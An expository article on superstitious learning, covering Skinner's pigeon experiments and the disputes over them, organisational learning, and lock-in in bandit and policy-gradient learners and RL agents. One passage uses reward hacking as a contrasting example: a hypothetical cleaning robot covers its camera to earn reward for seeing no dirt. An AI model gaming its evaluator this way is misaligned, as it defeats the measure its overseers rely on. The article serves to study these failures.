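# Superstitious learning in self-modifying systems, and how it differs from mistaken reasoning

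## What superstitious learning is

Superstitious learning occurs when a reward strengthens an action that came before it but did nothing to cause it. The strengthened habit then makes it harder to discover that the action had no effect. The term comes from experimental psychology, and researchers who study business organisations later adopted it. The idea applies to any system that repeats actions that were followed by reward.

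### Skinner's pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the founding experiment in his 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept each pigeon hungry, at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight, and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, and nothing the bird did changed the timing.

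Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One circled the cage counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept pushing its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. The sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

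Skinner explained this by operant conditioning, the process in which the consequences of an act change how often an animal performs it. Whatever a bird happens to be doing when the food hopper arrives, it becomes a little more likely to do again. It is then more likely to be making the same movement at the next arrival, which strengthens the movement further. On this account, the interval between feedings has to be short because a pigeon's behaviour grows more varied with time after a meal, and because every repetition without food weakens the habit. Fifteen seconds worked well, and a minute much less so. In one case, though, Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes after the habit had formed, and the habit showed no sign of weakening.

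One bird learned to hop sideways from its right foot to its left. When Skinner switched off the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before almost stopping. It began hopping again when timed feeding resumed. After Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and brought the food back, the bird started walking about the cage instead and never hopped again. He compared such habits to the rituals card players use to try to change their luck, and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

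### The dispute over the pigeons

Skinner's report was short and mostly anecdotal. The psychologist Kenneth Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that it omitted details such as the number of sessions, how Skinner identified the movements, and how close in time each one came to the food.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons food regardless of what the birds did, in some sessions every 12 seconds and in others at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer recorded their behaviour. One bird went through 111 daily sessions on a single schedule. The birds' behaviour between feedings had two parts. Soon after eating, they circled, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor, and these "interim activities" differed from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird settled into a "terminal response"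 that lasted until the food came. In all four birds, this response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Birds that had to peck a key to get food showed much the same pattern.

The strongest evidence against Skinner's account was the way pecking developed. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so this was what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning, this behaviour should have grown stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One inexperienced bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked before. Staddon and Simmelhag inferred that regular feeding produces food-related behaviour in anticipation of the next meal, signalled by the time since the last one. They did not think this explained every case, since other laboratories had seen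 birds persist in acts other than pecking.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reported nine experiments that mostly used Skinner's 15-second interval. Their birds behaved almost identically, stepping from side to side along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts. They did not peck the wall in the first experiment and seldom did so later. Timberlake and Lucas also trained some birds beforehand to peck or to turn, so that these acts would coincide with food more often than others, but neither act became dominant once food came regardless of what the birds did. When the hopper was moved to the middle of the floor, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the "superstitious" movements were parts of the pigeon's ordinary food-getting behaviour. They suggested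 that Skinner may have seen more variety because he watched mainly in the early stages of training and looked for differences between birds, though they admitted to having no strong evidence for this.

In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts from his later book *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner says he is still "quite sure" of his original observation and describes repeating it many times as a lecture demonstration.

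Later reviewers have mostly sided with the critics. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, reviewed studies of animals and people and found little support for accidental reinforcement. Pigeons that have learned to peck a key for food usually peck less once the food comes whether or not they peck, and often almost stop. Ring-necked doves fed on a timer behave much like pigeons, whereas chickens scratch and peck at the floor as their wild relatives do. These patterns are hard to explain if the habits form by accident. In one experiment with 20 students and three levers, only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that studies of people have a further weakness, because participants can convince themselves of a rule, which may then drive their behaviour.

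Some evidence supports the other side. In 1970 Allen Neuringer gave inexperienced pigeons food for each of just three key pecks, then switched to free food at irregular times, and the birds kept pecking. FORRT's public record of replications lists a successful 1989 replication of *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*. This evidence would probably not persuade Timberlake and Lucas. They argue that key pecking is a special case because it is so close to natural feeding that frequent food and a visible target can sustain it once a bird has learned it.

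Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe's *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023) tested whether six pigeons could tell what they had caused. Each bird pecked at a lit key until something happened, such as the light going out or food arriving. A peck triggered the event in half the trials and a timer triggered it in the other half. The bird then chose one of two side keys to report which had done so. The pigeons were most accurate when the event was a light going out and least accurate when it was food. They had no general bias towards reporting that a peck had caused the event, and showed one only where they already favoured the side key for that answer. Animals may therefore act as if they are in control even when they can detect that they are not.

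Monkeys have shown superstitious learning that no feeding instinct explains. *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (Jin, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which monkeys were given two sets of pictures. One set had a hidden order, and choosing the higher-ranked picture earned a reward. In the other set, rewards came at random, yet the monkeys behaved as though it too had an order.

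The critics do not dispute that the food came regardless of what the pigeons did. They dispute only whether the movements became frequent because they coincided with food. If the movements had another cause, Skinner's birds are a poor example of superstitious learning, but the process he described could still occur in other learners.

### Organisations that learn the wrong lesson

The second source of the term is *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how firms and public bodies learn. Levitt and March treat an organisation as a set of routines, which are its rules, procedures, strategies and habits of thought. An organisation uses a routine more after success and less after failure, where success means meeting a target. In their account, superstitious learning occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how actions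 and outcomes are linked.

They trace the problem mainly to situations in which whether an organisation is judged successful hardly depends on what it does. In a boom, or with a low target, almost any routine leads to success, so the organisation commits to whatever it happened to be doing early on and drops the alternatives. Targets can also have this effect in less obvious ways. If a firm keeps resetting its target to last year's result, it will land just above or just below the target more or less by chance. If every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some will stay above it for years and others below. Managers can make the same error. Companies promote people with good results, some of which were due to luck, so the executives who emerge overestimate how far they can control risk.

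Levitt and March also include the opposite case, in which everything fails and the organisation keeps changing its routines in search of one that works. Coincidence misleads the organisation here too, but no habit forms, so the case falls outside the narrower definition given below.

Maurizio Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for the phenomenon in mergers between American banks. The more successful managers judged their earlier acquisitions to have been, the worse the current one performed. Luck alone could produce some of that pattern, since an average result tends to follow an unusually good one. Zollo therefore added a stricter test. If experience were correcting the managers' judgement, the effect should shrink as a bank made more acquisitions, but it grew. The effect was weaker in banks whose past deals were more varied and in banks that systematically recorded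 what they had learned. Zollo's explanation differs a little from Levitt and March's. The outcome of a merger is hard to measure, so managers treat how much experience they have as a sign of competence and become more confident than their skill justifies.

### Contingency, and some other terms

The boom-time firm and the pigeon in Skinner's account have the same thing wrong, and a simple quantity expresses it. The *contingency* between an act and a reward is the chance of reward with the act minus the chance of reward without it:

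contingency = P(reward | act) − P(reward | no act)

Suppose that a learner performs some act on ten occasions, leaves it out on ten others, and counts the rewards.

| | Reward | No reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the act | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Without the act | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The contingency is 8/10 − 8/10 = 0, so the act makes no difference. But a learner that never omits the act sees only the top row, where reward follows the act 8 times out of 10, so the act seems to work. Even a few omissions may not help much. If the true chance of reward is 0.8 either way, a single trial without the act has a one-in-five chance of going unrewarded, and if it does, the act will appear to matter a great deal.

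In his 1948 paper, Skinner could call a reward "contingent" on a response simply because it came after the response. Later researchers distinguish contingency from closeness in time. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite experiments in which rewards made an act less frequent when they often came right after it but were just as likely at other times.

A learner's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The rule is often a set of probabilities, such as a pigeon hopping 60 per cent of the time, turning 30 per cent and standing still 10 per cent. Learning from reward means adjusting these probabilities after each result.

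Before a learner can adjust its behavior in response to a result, it has to decide what caused the result. This is *credit assignment*, and the credit can go to a rule or a change of method as well as to a single act. Skinner thought his pigeons credited whatever they were doing when the food arrived. A company that has had a good year could credit any of hundreds of decisions.

*Exploration* means trying something other than the currently preferred option to learn what it yields. It sacrifices some short-term performance, and success discourages it. Levitt and March observe that ordinary learning tends to eliminate the experiments that good learning needs. March's later essay *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* similarly argues that the better an organisation becomes at its existing procedures, the less attractive it finds experiments with others.

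The *evaluator* is the part of a system that scores acts, rules or changes to the system. In a company, it consists of the accounts and the targets managers compare them with. The moving targets that Levitt and March describe are a fault in the evaluator because they make the score nearly random.

In a *self-modifying learner*, feedback changes how the system learns, searches or judges results, as well as what it does. Levitt and March describe a version of this as "learning to learn". An organisation grows more skilled at a way of learning by using it, and chooses among ways of learning by their past results. Eurisko, a 1980s computer program that revised its own rules of thumb, is an example from artificial intelligence. In such a system, a lucky result can strengthen a way of learning, and the mistake then affects whatever the system learns afterwards.

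### The definition

Learning is superstitious when three things are true of it:

1. Reward followed the act, and the learner strengthened the act as a result.
2. The act does not raise the chance of reward; its contingency is zero or below.
3. The strengthened tendency hinders correction, usually because the learner now seldom does anything that could show it to be wrong.

The firm in a boom meets all three conditions. Good results followed its routines and entrenched them, other routines would have done as well, and the firm has stopped trying them. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a learner gives up the alternatives entirely. Random drift in its policy alone can cause this.

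The definition concerns the strength of a tendency to act, and it leaves open whether the learner believes anything. A pigeon can meet the three conditions without any belief about the food hopper. By contrast, *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a 2026 psychology paper, treats a superstition as primarily a belief that rests on a false idea of causation and need not show in behaviour. On that view, a person who avoids black cats can be superstitious even if no reward ever strengthened the habit.

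Several familiar failures of learning resemble superstitious learning but lack one of its conditions. In *reward hacking*, a system finds behaviour that really does raise its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera registers no dirt might learn to cover the camera. If it earns the reward on ten tries out of ten with the camera covered and on three out of ten with it clear, the contingency is 0.7. The robot has correctly learned what produces the reward, so making it try the alternatives would only confirm the lesson. The remedy is to change the evaluator.

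Levitt and March's "competency trap" fails the same condition. An organisation becomes good at an inferior procedure through practice, so that procedure gives it better results than a superior one it has hardly used. The organisation is right about which procedure currently works better, even though it is stuck with the inferior one.

Ordinary noise can mislead a learner for a while without doing lasting harm. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment by Rey and colleagues in which college students received rewards at irregular times regardless of what they did. Three of the nine students responded more for a time, apparently because a few rewards had happened to follow their responses. Nothing stopped later experience from undoing this effect, and the increases faded and did not recur when the students repeated the condition.

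Overfitting, in which a statistical model learns accidental patterns in its training data, does not hinder correction either, as long as the dataset is fixed. For example, a program might study a thousand old hospital records and find that patients whose file numbers end in seven recover more often. The pattern is a fluke, but the program's mistake does not affect the next thousand records, so anyone who checks the rule against them will see it fail. This check no longer works if the hospital lets the program decide who receives treatment and then retrains it on the results. Patients whose numbers end in seven would get more care and recover more often, and the new records would seem to confirm the rule.

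## How a chance reward becomes a fixed habit

A learner choosing between two equally good acts can end up repeating one of them forever. The simplest rule that produces this result is *linear reward-inaction*, under which a reward makes the act before it more likely and the absence of a reward changes nothing. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, trace the rule to Norman's work in mathematical psychology and, independently, to the engineers Shapiro and Narendra.

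### Two equally good acts

Let p be the probability that the learner takes act 1, so that it takes act 2 with probability 1 − p. Either act brings a reward with chance r, which makes the contingency zero. The step size a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one reward moves the policy:

- if act 1 brings a reward, p becomes p + a(1 − p)
- if act 2 brings a reward, p becomes p − ap
- if no reward comes, p stays where it is

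With p = 0.5 and a = 0.1, one reward for act 1 raises p to 0.55, and a second raises it to 0.595. Ten rewards in a row would raise p from 0.5 to 0.83.

The average effect of a trial is the sum of the possible changes, each weighted by its chance of happening. The chance that the learner takes act 1 and gets a reward is rp, and the chance that it takes act 2 and gets a reward is r(1 − p).

expected change in p = rp · a(1 − p) − r(1 − p) · ap = 0

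Feedback therefore pushes p up and down equally. It might seem that p should hover around its starting point, but nothing pulls it back there, and the random pushes add up. The quantity p(1 − p) shows how undecided the learner still is. It is 0.25 when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. The average *squared* change in p on one trial is

rp · a²(1 − p)² + r(1 − p) · a²p² = ra² · p(1 − p)

Since the expected value of p does not move, the expected value of p² rises by exactly this amount, and p(1 − p), which equals p − p², falls by it on average:

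expected new value of p(1 − p) = (1 − ra²) · p(1 − p)

With a = 0.1 and a reward on every trial (r = 1), the factor is 0.99, so the expected value of p(1 − p) halves about every 69 trials. After 500 trials it has fallen from 0.25 to less than 0.002. The random movement of p is called *drift*, and it can end only at 0 or 1.

The probability that a learner ends up always choosing act 1 equals its starting p. Suppose a thousand learners all start at p = 0.3. Their average p is expected to stay at 0.3, but each learner eventually reaches 0 or 1, so about 300 of them must end at 1.

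p approaches 0 or 1 but never reaches either, yet the learner eventually stops taking the losing act for good. The expected values of p(1 − p) over all future trials add up to p(1 − p)/(ra²), which is 25 for a learner that starts at one half with a = 0.1 and r = 1. Once p is close to 1, p(1 − p) nearly equals the chance of taking act 2, so because the total is finite, the learner takes act 2 only a finite number of times. This is lock-in, and it meets all three conditions in the definition of superstitious learning.

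A smaller step size delays lock-in but doesn't prevent it. At a = 0.01, the halving time is about 6,900 trials, and the odds of each outcome don't change. More frequent rewards speed up lock-in. At a = 0.1, halving takes about 350 trials if one act in five earns a reward, and 69 if every act does. Levitt and March's firm in a boom resembles the second case, since nearly everything it tries seems to work.

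As long as the acts remain equally good, the habit doesn't reduce the learner's reward. If act 2 later improves, the learner will miss the extra reward because it has stopped trying that act and won't discover the change.

### When one act is better

Now suppose that act 1 brings a reward 90 per cent of the time and act 2 only 80 per cent. If r₁ and r₂ are these chances, the expected change in p becomes a(r₁ − r₂) · p(1 − p). This is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so on average the learner moves towards the better act. But the change is tiny when p is near zero, so a learner that almost always chooses the worse act corrects itself very slowly.

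A learner can settle permanently on the worse act, act 2, because each reward for it multiplies p, the probability of trying act 1, by 1 − a. If p starts at 0.5, a = 0.1 and the learner happens to earn a run of rewards from act 2, p goes 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than 5, however long the run lasts. Because the total is finite, there is a positive probability that the learner never tries act 1. Lamberton and colleagues prove that the learner settles permanently on act 2 with a probability of at least (1 − p)^(1/(r₂a)), where p is the starting probability of trying act 1 and r₂ is the probability that act 2 is rewarded when tried.

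In this example the guaranteed minimum is about 0.0002. The true figure is much larger, because p can also drift down in stages. For small steps and acts of similar quality, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 ends on the worse act with probability roughly 1/(1 + e^k), where k = (r₁ − r₂)/(a · r̄) and r̄ is the average of the two reward chances. The table's last column gives the time the average pull alone would take to raise p from 0.5 to 0.99.

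| Step size a | Chance that the worse act wins | Trials to reach p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 24 per cent | 460 |
| 0.05 | about 9 per cent | 920 |
| 0.01 | less than 1 in 100,000 | 4,600 |

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* states the general result that the rule always ends up selecting one act every time, sometimes the wrong one, and that a small enough step size makes this error as rare as one likes. But how small the step must be depends on the difference between the acts' rewards, which the learner does not know.

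### Policy gradients that commit too early

Modern reinforcement learning often uses *policy-gradient* methods, which give each act a score and turn the scores into probabilities. They usually do this with the *softmax* formula, which makes an act's probability proportional to e raised to its score. After each reward, the method shifts the scores in the direction estimated to raise the average reward. Many versions first subtract a number, called a *baseline*, from the reward. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, and programmers have mostly used it to reduce the updates' random variation.

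Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found that the baseline can also determine whether a learner gets stuck. Their simplest task had two acts, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. They used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the act just taken and so makes large changes after rare acts. With a baseline of −1, the rewards of 1 and 0 count as 2 and 1, so whichever act the learner takes becomes more likely. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of the runs settled on the act that gave no reward. The rewards contained no noise, so chance affected only which acts the learner tried.

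Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour and attribute it to a vicious cycle between sampling and updating, in which a bad update leads to worse choices, which lead to more bad updates. The arithmetic is the same as for reward-inaction. Each choice of the worse act moves the score by at least a fixed amount, so the chance of trying the better act shrinks geometrically, and the sum of those chances over all trials is finite.

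Reducing the random variation in a learner's updates does not necessarily help it find the best act. Chung and colleagues built a task with three acts, which gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and calculated the baseline that makes the updates vary least. That baseline can fall below 0.7. Taking the second-best act then strengthens it, and the learner may settle on it. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates vary more, but every trial raises the probability of the best act, whichever act the learner takes, and the learner is certain to reach the best act.

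Similar behaviour appeared in a larger task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Learners with low baselines stopped varying their behaviour early and tended to get stuck on inferior policies. With the lowest baseline, they settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Learners with high baselines generally earned more, but they kept varying their behaviour and never quite settled on the best route.

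Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) made this idea measurable in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* by defining a *committal rate*. If a learner is forced to take the same act on every trial, and the total probability it gives to all other acts falls like 1/t^α after t trials, its committal rate for that act is α. A learner can be certain of reaching the best act only if its committal rate for every inferior act is at most 1.

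The threshold is 1 because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a learner whose chance of trying something else falls like 1/t will eventually try something else. If the chance falls like 1/t², the sum is finite and the learner may never try anything else again. The natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate, since the probability of the other acts falls exponentially. So does a *normalised* version, which rescales every update to the same length. Mei and colleagues prove that both have a positive probability of settling permanently on any act, good or bad.

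Mei and colleagues also prove a tradeoff between speed and reliability for a broad class of methods that have no outside information about which act is best. A method that is certain to reach the best act cannot reduce its error faster than 1/t, and any method that sometimes converges faster has some chance of failing permanently. They suggest that this is why popular methods such as PPO, which they regard as descendants of the natural policy gradient, give such different results when programmers change only the random seed. That is a plausible extension of the theory, but the theorem covers much simpler learners whose payoffs have no noise.

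If failure is a matter of luck, repeating the run helps. Mei and colleagues recommend doing several independent runs and keeping the best. At the 22 per cent failure rate in Chung's example, three independent runs would all fail about 1 per cent of the time.

### Why plain softmax keeps trying

The plain softmax method lacks the natural gradient's division, and this protects it. When the learner takes an act, the act's score rises by the learning rate (the method's step size) times the reward times one minus the act's current probability. The last factor shrinks the increase as the act becomes more probable. At a probability of 0.5, the increase is half of its maximum, and at 0.99 it is only a hundredth.

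Suppose there are two acts and the learner has taken the first many times in a row, receiving a reward of 1 each time. Let ε be the probability of the second act and η the learning rate. Each further reward widens the gap between the two acts' scores by about 2ηε, which reduces ε by about 2ηε². After t consecutive rewards, ε is therefore about 1/(2ηt). With η = 0.1, the second act still has a probability of about 1 in 200 after a thousand consecutive rewards. Under linear reward-inaction with a = 0.1, its probability would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵.

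Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, used this property to prove that plain softmax reaches the best act with probability 1 if the learning rate is constant and small enough. In *Small steps no more* (2025), Mei and several of the same colleagues extended the result to any constant learning rate. They first show that the learner never ends up sampling only one act for ever, then that the best act is among those it keeps sampling, and finally that the steady pull towards the best act outweighs the accumulated noise. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by adding up the squared probabilities of all the inferior acts over all trials. The expected total is finite, so each of those probabilities must go to zero.

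Both proofs by Mei's groups assume that no two acts have the same average reward, so they do not cover two equally good acts, the case in which reward-inaction drifts. In that case, the expected change in the softmax scores is also zero, so chance decides which act the learner favours at any given time, although the brake keeps it trying the other.

A guarantee that holds "with probability 1" also doesn't limit how long the learner takes. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four acts whose average payoffs were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs soon found the best act. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. The stuck runs were almost certain to choose an inferior act. Updates shrink as the learner nears certainty, which keeps the other acts possible but also makes recovery extremely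 slow.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, shows how luck can leave a learner stuck on the worse of two good acts. The learner has two good acts to choose from, one very slightly better than the other, and several clearly bad ones. As the bad acts lose probability, the good ones gain it. If one good act gets ahead by luck, the learner takes it more often, so it gains more of the probability that the bad acts are losing. Lattimore writes that the method effectively "picks a winner" at random. By the time the bad acts have almost disappeared, one good act has nearly all the probability, and it may be the wrong one for the rest of the run.

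Avoiding this requires a learning rate no larger than roughly the square of the gap between the two best acts. In Lattimore's simulations the gap was 0.002, so its square was 0.000004. When there are only two acts, a rate just below the gap itself is enough. The analysis treats time as continuous, but the simulations used the ordinary step-by-step method and showed the same behaviour. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the positive half of the result to ordinary steps, guaranteeing good performance when the learning rate is small enough for the gap.

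### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can also teach a learner to avoid an act that is worth taking. Denrell and March (2001) named this superstitious avoidance the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They named it after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one (recounted in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*).

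Suppose a risky act gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while a safe act always gives 0. The risky act is better by an average of 0.2 per trial. The learner keeps a running total of the rewards from the risky act and switches permanently to the safe act as soon as the total falls below zero.

Let h be the chance that the total ever drops one point below its current value. It drops immediately with chance 0.4. Otherwise, with chance 0.6, the learner gains a point, and the total must then drop two points, one at a time, with chance h for each.

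h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The total rises by 0.2 per trial on average, so some learners must never abandon the better act, which rules out 1. Two thirds of learners therefore abandon it permanently. 40% do so after one trial, and about half have done so by the third.

If the odds are reversed, so that the risky act pays +1 with chance 0.4 and −1 with chance 0.6, the equation becomes h = 0.6 + 0.4h². Its solutions are 1 and 1.5, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, h must be 1. Every learner therefore drops the bad act, after five trials on average. Even a learner put ten points ahead by early luck would drop it, after 55 more trials on average. A learner that overrates an act keeps taking it and collects the evidence that corrects the mistake, while one that underrates an act stops collecting evidence.

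The learner in the stove example can compare each result with the known reward of the safe act. The reward-inaction learner makes no such comparison, so it can keep a mistaken preference for the worse act indefinitely. It keeps strengthening an act that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, even if the other would have succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even when the learner has no dislike of risk. In the stove example, an act that always gave a reward of 0.2 would be worth exactly as much as the risky act, but no learner would abandon the steady one.

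The bias can appear even if the learner does not give up an act completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner that only takes fewer samples after a bad start. The payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is not. Its expected final average is −0.14, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because the later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling.

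One of Denrell's practical examples is product reviews. If shoppers avoid badly reviewed products and only buyers write reviews, an unfairly bad rating lasts longer than an unfairly good one. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, by Rich and Gureckis, describes a similar trap in which people attend to only some features of the things they are sorting and miss the information that would correct a bias. Careful statistical reasoning doesn't automatically prevent such biases. In *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), even an optimal experimenter stops experimenting only after a bad outcome.

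In people, however, missing information does not fully explain slow adaptation. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared participants who saw only the result of their own choice with others who also saw what the rejected option would have paid. If the hot stove effect were the only cause of slow adaptation, people who saw both results should have adapted equally well whether an option was getting better or worse. But they chose the better option less often when values were rising (52 per cent) than when they were falling (64 per cent). The gap was larger among those who saw only their own result (44 against 67 per cent), so missing information may account for some of it.

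### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy is to keep sampling. In the stove example, suppose a learner that has quit still tries the risky act on one trial in twenty and adds the results to its running total. The total rises by 0.2 per sample on average, so it is certain to return to zero, after about five samples, or a hundred trials. The learner may quit again after that, but it always resumes, and eventually it stops quitting for good.

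Chung and colleagues prove a similar result for the natural policy gradient. The learner chooses its acts from a separate sampling policy and corrects each update for how likely that policy was to choose the act. It then reaches the best act whatever the baseline, as long as the smallest probability in the sampling policy falls more slowly than 1/√t. A fixed minimum of 1 per cent for every act would satisfy this. A common alternative, entropy regularisation, rewards the learner for remaining unpredictable, but this also stops it from ever committing fully to the best act.

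Patience helps for the same reason. If the learner in the stove example quits only when its total reaches −5, the chance of abandoning the good act falls from two thirds to (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. But it then takes 25 trials on average to drop the bad act, instead of five. Denrell and March describe this as a general trade-off, in which slower or less precise adaptation protects good options that start badly but prolongs the use of bad ones.

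Averaging makes a learner less responsive to each new reward as it gains experience. The hundredth result counts for only a hundredth of an ordinary average, whereas a constant step size gives every new reward the same power to move the policy. Lamberton and colleagues show that reward-inaction never settles on the worse act if the step on trial n is 1/(n + 1). Even if the worse act brings a reward every time, n repetitions only divide the probability of the better act by n + 1. This is the slow 1/t decline again, so the better act is bound to come up. If the two acts are equally good, this learner ends with some mixture of them instead of locking in to one.

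The drawback is that learning is slow. *How fast is the bandit?* gives the rate at which the probability of choosing the worse act shrinks. For acts that succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time, this probability falls like 1/n^0.1 with these steps, where n is the number of trials, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many trials. Larger steps speed up learning, but if they are too large, the system can again settle on the worse act.

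*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient reaches the best act if the baseline is the current policy's average reward. The paper attributes this mainly to updates that commit the learner less strongly to an act, and to a lesser extent to reduced variation. When a learner nearly always takes one act, its average reward is close to the reward for that act. Another such reward is therefore close to the baseline and hardly strengthens the act.

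Subtracting the average reward turns the update into a comparison, much like the contingency. If two acts both produce a reward of 1 every time, a baseline of 1 removes drift, because no result differs from the baseline. If both produce a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of trials and 0 otherwise, a baseline of 0.8 turns a success into +0.2 and a failure into −0.8. The average square of these signals is 0.16, compared with 0.8 without a baseline, so chance results still move the policy, but about five times more slowly.

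## Examples from reinforcement learning

The learners in the previous section chose between acts in a situation that never changed. Most reinforcement-learning systems choose based on what they observe, such as their position in a maze or the wording of a question. Such a system can learn a useful act but associate it with the wrong cue.

### A route that makes a cue predictive

An agent's own behaviour can create a misleading cue. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small T-shaped maze. It must then travel to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and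 has to remember it.

With practice the agent finds the two shortest routes, an upper one after a green signal and a lower one after a purple signal. From then on, its position shows which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal, follow the path it is on and still reach the right goal every time.

To test whether this had happened, Suau and his co-authors put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembered the signal could have crossed back, but the trained agents could no longer pick the correct goal. They could have reached the same situations in the original maze by wandering from one path to the other, but they had stopped doing so.

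The formal definition compares what the agent's own data show with what would happen if someone intervened. Let s be the full state of affairs, including the history, and let Φ(s) be the part of it that the agent uses, which here is its position. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and some act a, at least one of these holds:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

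R is the reward and s′ is the next state. The operator *do*, from the study of causation, means setting something by intervention and then allowing for every history consistent with it, including histories the policy never produces. An agent always receives +1 when it reaches the green goal by its usual route. If an experimenter places it there instead, it might have seen either signal, so it receives +1 or −1, and the average is zero if the two signals are equally common.

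Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in this maze and two other small grid worlds, with ten runs of each. PPO learns only from the agent's latest behaviour, while DQN stores past experience and keeps learning from it. In the second world, the agent had to fetch a key near the start of a corridor and then open a door at the far end. The test started the agent near the door without the key, though it had always had the key there before. In the third, a diversion sign forced the agent into a row outside its usual route. The agent could see which row it was in, so its failure there did not depend on memory.

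In all three worlds, the PPO agents' test scores rose at first, along with their training scores, but fell once the agents had settled on one route, so they had learned a more general solution and then lost it. DQN agents that stored 100,000 steps of experience did well in both the original and the altered worlds. When they stored only the latest 10,000 steps, their scores on the icy maze fell too, because by then the memory contained little except the route they had settled on.

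Continued exploration helped, much as it did for the simpler learners. A DQN agent with the small memory kept its general solution if it continued to take random actions 10 per cent of the time. PPO agents also kept theirs in the icy maze when random actions replaced 20 per cent of their choices. Random actions were not enough in the key-and-door world, probably because an agent that starts beside the key rarely wanders to the far end without it.

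The agent's rule for choosing a goal fits the definition of superstition, but walking to the nearer goal does not, since on the usual route only that goal earns the reward. On this route, "choose by position" and "choose by the signal" both succeed every time, so replacing the second rule with the first has a contingency of zero. Rewards still follow the first rule and strengthen it, and the agent no longer visits the places where the two rules disagree, so all three conditions hold. Unlike a lucky streak, which eventually ends, the link between position and signal is reliable for as long as the agent keeps to its route, so more experience there would not correct the rule.

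Suau and colleagues built these worlds to make the mechanism easy to see, and they leave open how much it affects realistic tasks. They do cite earlier studies in which agents in more complicated environments relied on a timer, their own posture or the sequence of their previous actions.

### Deceptive games

Bontrager and colleagues applied the word "superstition" to artificial agents in *Superstition in the Network* (2019). They trained A2C, a policy-gradient method that also learns to predict future reward, on four video games designed to mislead players, and compared it with six planning programs. Several of the games reliably fooled A2C, but in different ways than they fooled the planners.

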